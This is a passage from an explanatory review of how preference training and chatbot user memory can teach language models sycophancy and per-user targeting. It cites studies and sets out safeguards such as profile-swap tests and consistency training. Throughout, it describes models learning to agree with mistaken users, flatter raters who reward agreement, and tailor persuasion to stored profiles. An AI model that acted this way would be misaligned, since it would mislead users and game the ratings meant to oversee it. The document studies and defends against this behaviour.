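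Removing only half of the extra length may be reasonable, since some longer answers are better. Ferrara and colleagues tested whether the policy still reflected the annotators' length preference by using it to predict their votes on new pairs. The small model trained with DPO was 12.6 percentage points more accurate when the two answers differed in length than when they didn't, a sign that it had learned the annotators' preference. BA-DPO cut this gap to 2 points or less. R-DPO, which uses a fixed length penalty, removed 77% of the extra length, but its gap was −4 points, so it had probably begun to favour short answers too much.

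Rater identifiers did little to improve the policy. In both the simulation and MultiPref, a single bias estimate for the whole pool worked about as well as separate estimates for each annotator. The identifiers were more useful for describing the annotators. On the simulated attribute that divided annotators, individual estimates predicted 75% of new votes, compared with 65% for the pooled estimate. A developer could use individual estimates to find an unusual annotator while labelling is still under way.

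Even that audit depends on how the company assigns work. The method can compare two annotators' biases only if a chain of shared comparisons connects the annotators. If only nurses judge medical questions, and they judge nothing else, the company can't tell from the votes whether nurses favour long answers more than other annotators do.

BA-DPO also removes only the biases that the developer declares. In a test with the simulated annotators, the researchers declared the preference for women's names but not the preference for Black names. The share of signatures with Black names stayed at 98.6%, almost the same as under DPO. The correction also removed only 28% of the shift toward women's names, instead of 89%. The policy had concentrated its signatures on Black women's names, so the undeclared preference for Black names also kept the share of women's names high.

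Methods that correct only length likewise leave formatting uncorrected. When R-DPO shortened the small model's answers, 63% still contained Markdown, the markup used for headings and lists, compared with 62% under DPO and 58% before training. These differences are within the noise. With a penalty four times as strong, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the share with Markdown rose to 70%, which fits the earlier finding that correcting one bias can push a policy towards another.

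Even after declaring the attribute, a developer can't tell from votes alone how much of it the policy should have, because votes don't separate a shared bias from quality. By default, BA-DPO returns the policy to roughly the starting model's rate. The developer can instead set a target. In one experiment, Ferrara and colleagues did this to reduce the share of women's names from 96% to about 50% without using more votes. An even split is a plausible target for names, but length has no equally obvious target. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgements by annotators known to be unbiased, though a developer would first need a way to identify those annotators without relying on the votes.

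## Memory of the user

Many chatbots have user memory, which stores information about a person and adds it to the model's input in later conversations. If that person rates some of those conversations, the stored information becomes a cue about the rater, much like an identifier.

### From old conversations to new input

After a conversation, a language model reads the transcript and writes down whatever seems worth keeping, for example that the user has signed a lease for a bakery. The system saves these notes outside the model. When the user returns, the system places some of them before her new message, often in the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model reads first. The model's weights don't change, so it remembers her only by reading the notes.

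Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested a simple form of memory in *Tailored to you*. At the end of each day, they generated a running summary of everything a participant had discussed and put it into the next day's system prompt. Other systems keep many separate notes. They convert each note and the new message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and retrieve the notes most similar to the message.

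Claude and ChatGPT both store memories about users and draw on them when answering, according to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes a ChatGPT feature from June 2026 that connects to a user's financial accounts and saves "financial memories". Companies reveal little about how they build and use these memories, and outside researchers can't test the commercial features directly, so experiments have to imitate the features.

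Memory can make a user recognisable without recording her name. In the 50-rater example, praise raised the model's expected reward only if a cue was more than 4.9 times as likely to appear with the praise-loving rater as with another rater. Suppose three facts are true of her, and each is independently true of half the other raters. A message that reveals two of them gives a ratio of 4, which is too low. A memory containing all three, gathered over several months, gives a ratio of 8, which is high enough. A note that she gets annoyed when people doubt her is even more useful to the model, because it describes how she reacts to answers.

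Memory may also encourage people to reveal more. Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of personal details participants shared grew by about 0.16 per session with an ordinary chatbot and 0.25 with one that had memory. This result was exploratory, and they did not correct for the many outcomes they tested.

### Reading a profile and being rewarded for it

A finished model can read that a user dislikes doubt and soften its answer, even if no user with such a note ever rated anything in its training. Training on rated conversations that include the notes could strengthen this habit by tying approval to them. A developer can separate the two effects by training one copy of the model on rated conversations with memory and another on rated conversations without it. Invented figures for how often each version agrees with a mistaken user show the comparison:

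| Version of the model | No profile | Profile of a user who rewards agreement | Effect of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Trained without memory | 35% | 46% | +11 points |
| Trained with memory | 35% | 60% | +25 points |

The profile already had a 10-point effect on the model before training. The 14-point difference between the last two rows is what the model learned from having memory in the rated conversations. A study that tests only finished commercial models can't isolate this difference, because it has no copy of the model trained without memory for comparison.

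The first effect can still speed up the second. If a profile raises the share of agreeing answers from 2% to 9%, raters see more than four times as many of them, so training has more to reinforce. The closest evidence that training does this is still the simulation in which notes about the user let a policy single out the 2% of users who were susceptible.

### How profiles change a finished model

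In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, by Jain, Park and colleagues, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had a language model read each student's history in chunks of 5,000 tokens and build up a memory profile.

The study tested five models on ten requests for advice from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that they had. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers, and on a sample of them it agreed with the majority of three people 81.5% of the time.

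| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

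These large increases don't show that the models tailored their answers to each student. Unlike the conversations, the profile came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may have mattered more than the facts in the profile. Unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. The Llama figures are less reliable because some contexts made the model produce gibberish and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversation histories.

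The same study found clearer signs of tailoring in explanations of political topics, where students rated how well each explanation matched their own views. Adding a student's conversations made no difference on average. But the match was better when the model had a more accurate idea of the student's politics. Each step in accuracy went with an increase of 0.20 points on a four-point scale for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

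In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested whether the content of a profile matters by giving 14 models either the user's own profile or someone else's. They wrote 3,298 messages for synthetic users, each designed to elicit agreement. They counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
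|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 points |
| Another user's profile | little change |
| The user's own profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| The user's own profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 points |
| A long technical conversation only | −1.45 points |

The right profile moved every model in the same direction, from +0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to +21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile had a different effect, which shows that the models responded to the profile's content. But the researchers wrote each message for a particular user, so the right profile was also the one relevant to the message. A model could respond to that profile because it made the user's claim seem more plausible, without having learned anything about which people reward agreement.

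In this test, a user's tone mattered more than her profile. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that showed little openness to disagreement and 14.0% of messages that welcomed it. A developer who removes stored notes therefore still leaves a strong cue in the message itself.

Memory causes other problems besides agreement. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested six models with four memory systems on 1,700 items, using long conversation histories for 20 people. A language model scored the items on irrelevant personal details and sycophancy. For the rest, about half of the total, the score depended on how similar a model's answers to related questions were. Overall scores fell by between 26.2% and 61.1% compared with the same models without memory. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, where a higher score is better:

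| What the items test | Without memory | With memory (four systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving personal details out of unrelated answers | 99.9 | 38.0–77.6 |
| Giving varied answers to related questions | 71.9 | 54.0–63.3 |
| Resisting a user's false factual claims | 81.0 | 37.8–44.4 |
| Rejecting false claims about the user's own past | 68.5 | 22.2–26.8 |

The first row partly reflects the design, since a model with no memory has no personal details to bring up. The third row bears most directly on sycophancy, though it rests on only 100 items. Hu and colleagues also found that the memory systems retrieved notes even when none were relevant. If a user whose notes were all about cooking asked how two web protocols differ, the system would still give the model the closest matches. After an adjustment for length, the models gave the retrieved notes more than twice as much attention as the question.

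None of these studies trained a policy on ratings from users with memory, so they measure only the first of the two effects.

### How much personal information adds to persuasion

Targeting helps a model only if knowing the person raises the reward. Experiments on political persuasion give one indication of how much it does. In the largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model that argued for it.

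The researchers tried three ways of using personal information: putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, training models on conversations labelled with personal details, and using a personalised reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies. The last two methods also used nine facts such as age, gender and political party. On average, personal information added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any study.

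| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A reward model for persuasion, on open models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

An average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so the gain from personal information was less than a twentieth of the total. Later work also suggests that a model's persuasiveness depends on how much information it can supply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI beat specially coached elite debaters by 4.1 points. When they limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead disappeared.

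Some smaller studies report bigger effects. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites a debate experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponent, had an 81.7% higher chance of increasing agreement. But according to Rahman and colleagues, the comparison was with human debaters, so the figure also includes any advantage GPT-4 had without this information.

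Rahman and colleagues isolated the effect better. They asked 240 people with investing experience to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a preassigned ranking, and then rank them again. When the AI framed the same evidence around a participant's circumstances and values, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% otherwise. The odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking doubled (confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

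The tailored arguments didn't detectably change how participants rated the AI's quality, correctness or trustworthiness, though with 240 participants the study could have missed a small effect. In a case like this, training on thumbs-up clicks would do little to reinforce the tailoring, because it rewards ratings rather than changed minds. A policy might learn the tailoring quickly if it were trained on whether people followed its advice.

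The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues was larger and also found little effect on ratings. Its 992 participants asked a chatbot for relationship advice. Some used a chatbot with memory, some used one given a profile from a survey, and the rest used one with neither. People noticed the personalisation, but they didn't find the personalised chatbots more useful or competent, or feel closer to them. In the first session, participants in the memory group were less inclined to take the advice, even though the chatbot had no memories yet. The instruction to personalise is a likely cause, and it may also explain part of the increase in sycophancy that Jain and colleagues measured.

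A small average effect limits how much a policy can gain from targeting everyone, but the policy could still gain a lot from a few people. An average of 0.43 points could mean that everybody moved by 0.43, or that 2% of people moved by 21.5 and the rest not at all. We can't tell from the published average which is closer to the truth. The persuasion experiments also used a few facts and one stated opinion, while a chatbot's memory may record months of reactions.

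It's also unclear whether these results apply to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by an average of up to 19.7 percentage points. But how much a version of the AI changed opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it produced (the correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions). Personal information could therefore affect what people do more, or less, than it affects what they say they believe.

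### What memory is good for

A user with memory switched on doesn't have to explain her situation every time. Memory can also help a chatbot adapt as her needs change. If the woman with the bakery plan has already signed the lease, it's useless to advise her not to, and a good adviser would move on to how she'll pay the rent. A chatbot with a note that she signed should do the same, whether or not she enjoys the answer.

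Memory systems vary widely in how well they recall such facts. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini answered 77.9% of questions about past conversations correctly with the best system, 48.7% with simple retrieval and 6.1% with the worst system. But the best system also overused memories more, scoring 41.9 on *OP-Bench* against 56.0 for simple retrieval. A developer who compared only recall would choose it without seeing this problem.

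### Safeguards

A developer can test for targeting by asking the model the same question with different user profiles. She keeps the facts that should affect the advice, such as the lease and the savings, and changes only a trait that shouldn't, such as whether the user welcomes criticism. If the model then mentions the missing rent more or less often, it is responding to what the user wants to hear. Running the test on copies trained with and without memory would show how much of this effect came from training with memory.

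The work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is good evidence that swapping profiles can detect differences and that the choice of profile matters. Swapping in an unrelated profile had little effect, so a developer who tried only random profiles might conclude that memory was harmless. She would also need about 80 independent answers per profile to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad answers from 20% to 40%, and about 570 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 27%.

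Consistency training tries to remove the difference. The developer samples answers to one question under two profiles, m and m′, and subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy's distributions differ:

penalty = λ · KL(policy given x and m ‖ policy given x and m′)

A large λ makes the policy treat both users alike. In the earlier example with rater identifiers, the policy would give the long bakery answer to about 60% of each group, instead of 88% of one and 12% of the other. This removes the targeting but leaves any shared bias, because a model that flatters everyone is still consistent across users.

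The memory studies above didn't test consistency training. The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who tried prompts that told the model to check whether notes were relevant, and methods that condensed the notes. With GPT-4o mini, the stronger methods improved *OP-Bench* scores by up to 20.0% but often reduced recall, by up to 8.5%. The gentler ones preserved recall but improved scores by at most 6.7%. Consistency training could involve a similar trade-off if the swapped profiles differ in facts that the model should use.

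Keeping memory out of rated conversations removes the notes as a cue during training. If the chatbot uses memory and the developer deletes the notes only afterwards, the policy trains on answers that begin "Since you've already signed the lease" with nothing in the input to explain them, which could teach it to make up facts about people. Switching memory off for a random sample of conversations and training only on those ratings would avoid this. However, user ratings would then not teach the policy to use memory well, and it could still learn to use the user's wording as a cue. None of these experiments tested this safeguard, so the case for it rests on the earlier argument that targeting needs a cue.

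It also doesn't stop a finished model from softening its answers when it is given a user's profile. To prevent this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out, or summarising them differently, when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement. The system would have to recognise such questions before the model answers, and the researchers didn't test whether it can.

The developer could instead keep memory in the input and have someone other than the user rate the answer. The model then has notes about the user but none about the hidden rater's tastes. If the developer asks the rater which answer this user would like, the rater will predict the user's approval from the notes, and training will again reward flattery for people who enjoy it. Asking which answer would serve the user best avoids this, as long as the rater can tell which one that is.

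Evidence from existing preference data is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. When users made invalid moral claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where people rate answers to their own questions, but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Across all claims, however, the lead was largest, at 10.6 points, among Anthropic's paid crowdworkers, who were asked to judge as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in their questions and models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who rates.

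A language model could do the rating more cheaply and without showing a stranger the user's notes. But its instructions can reintroduce the problem. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write a scoring guide for "supportiveness", the guide rewarded answers that validated the user's views. They trained a small Llama model with guides for 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and with guides for the opposite of each. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the guides for the original values and 36.9% with the guides for their opposites, and it was higher with the original guide for all 20 values. A developer who replaces the user with a model judge would therefore need to run the profile-swap test on the judge as well.
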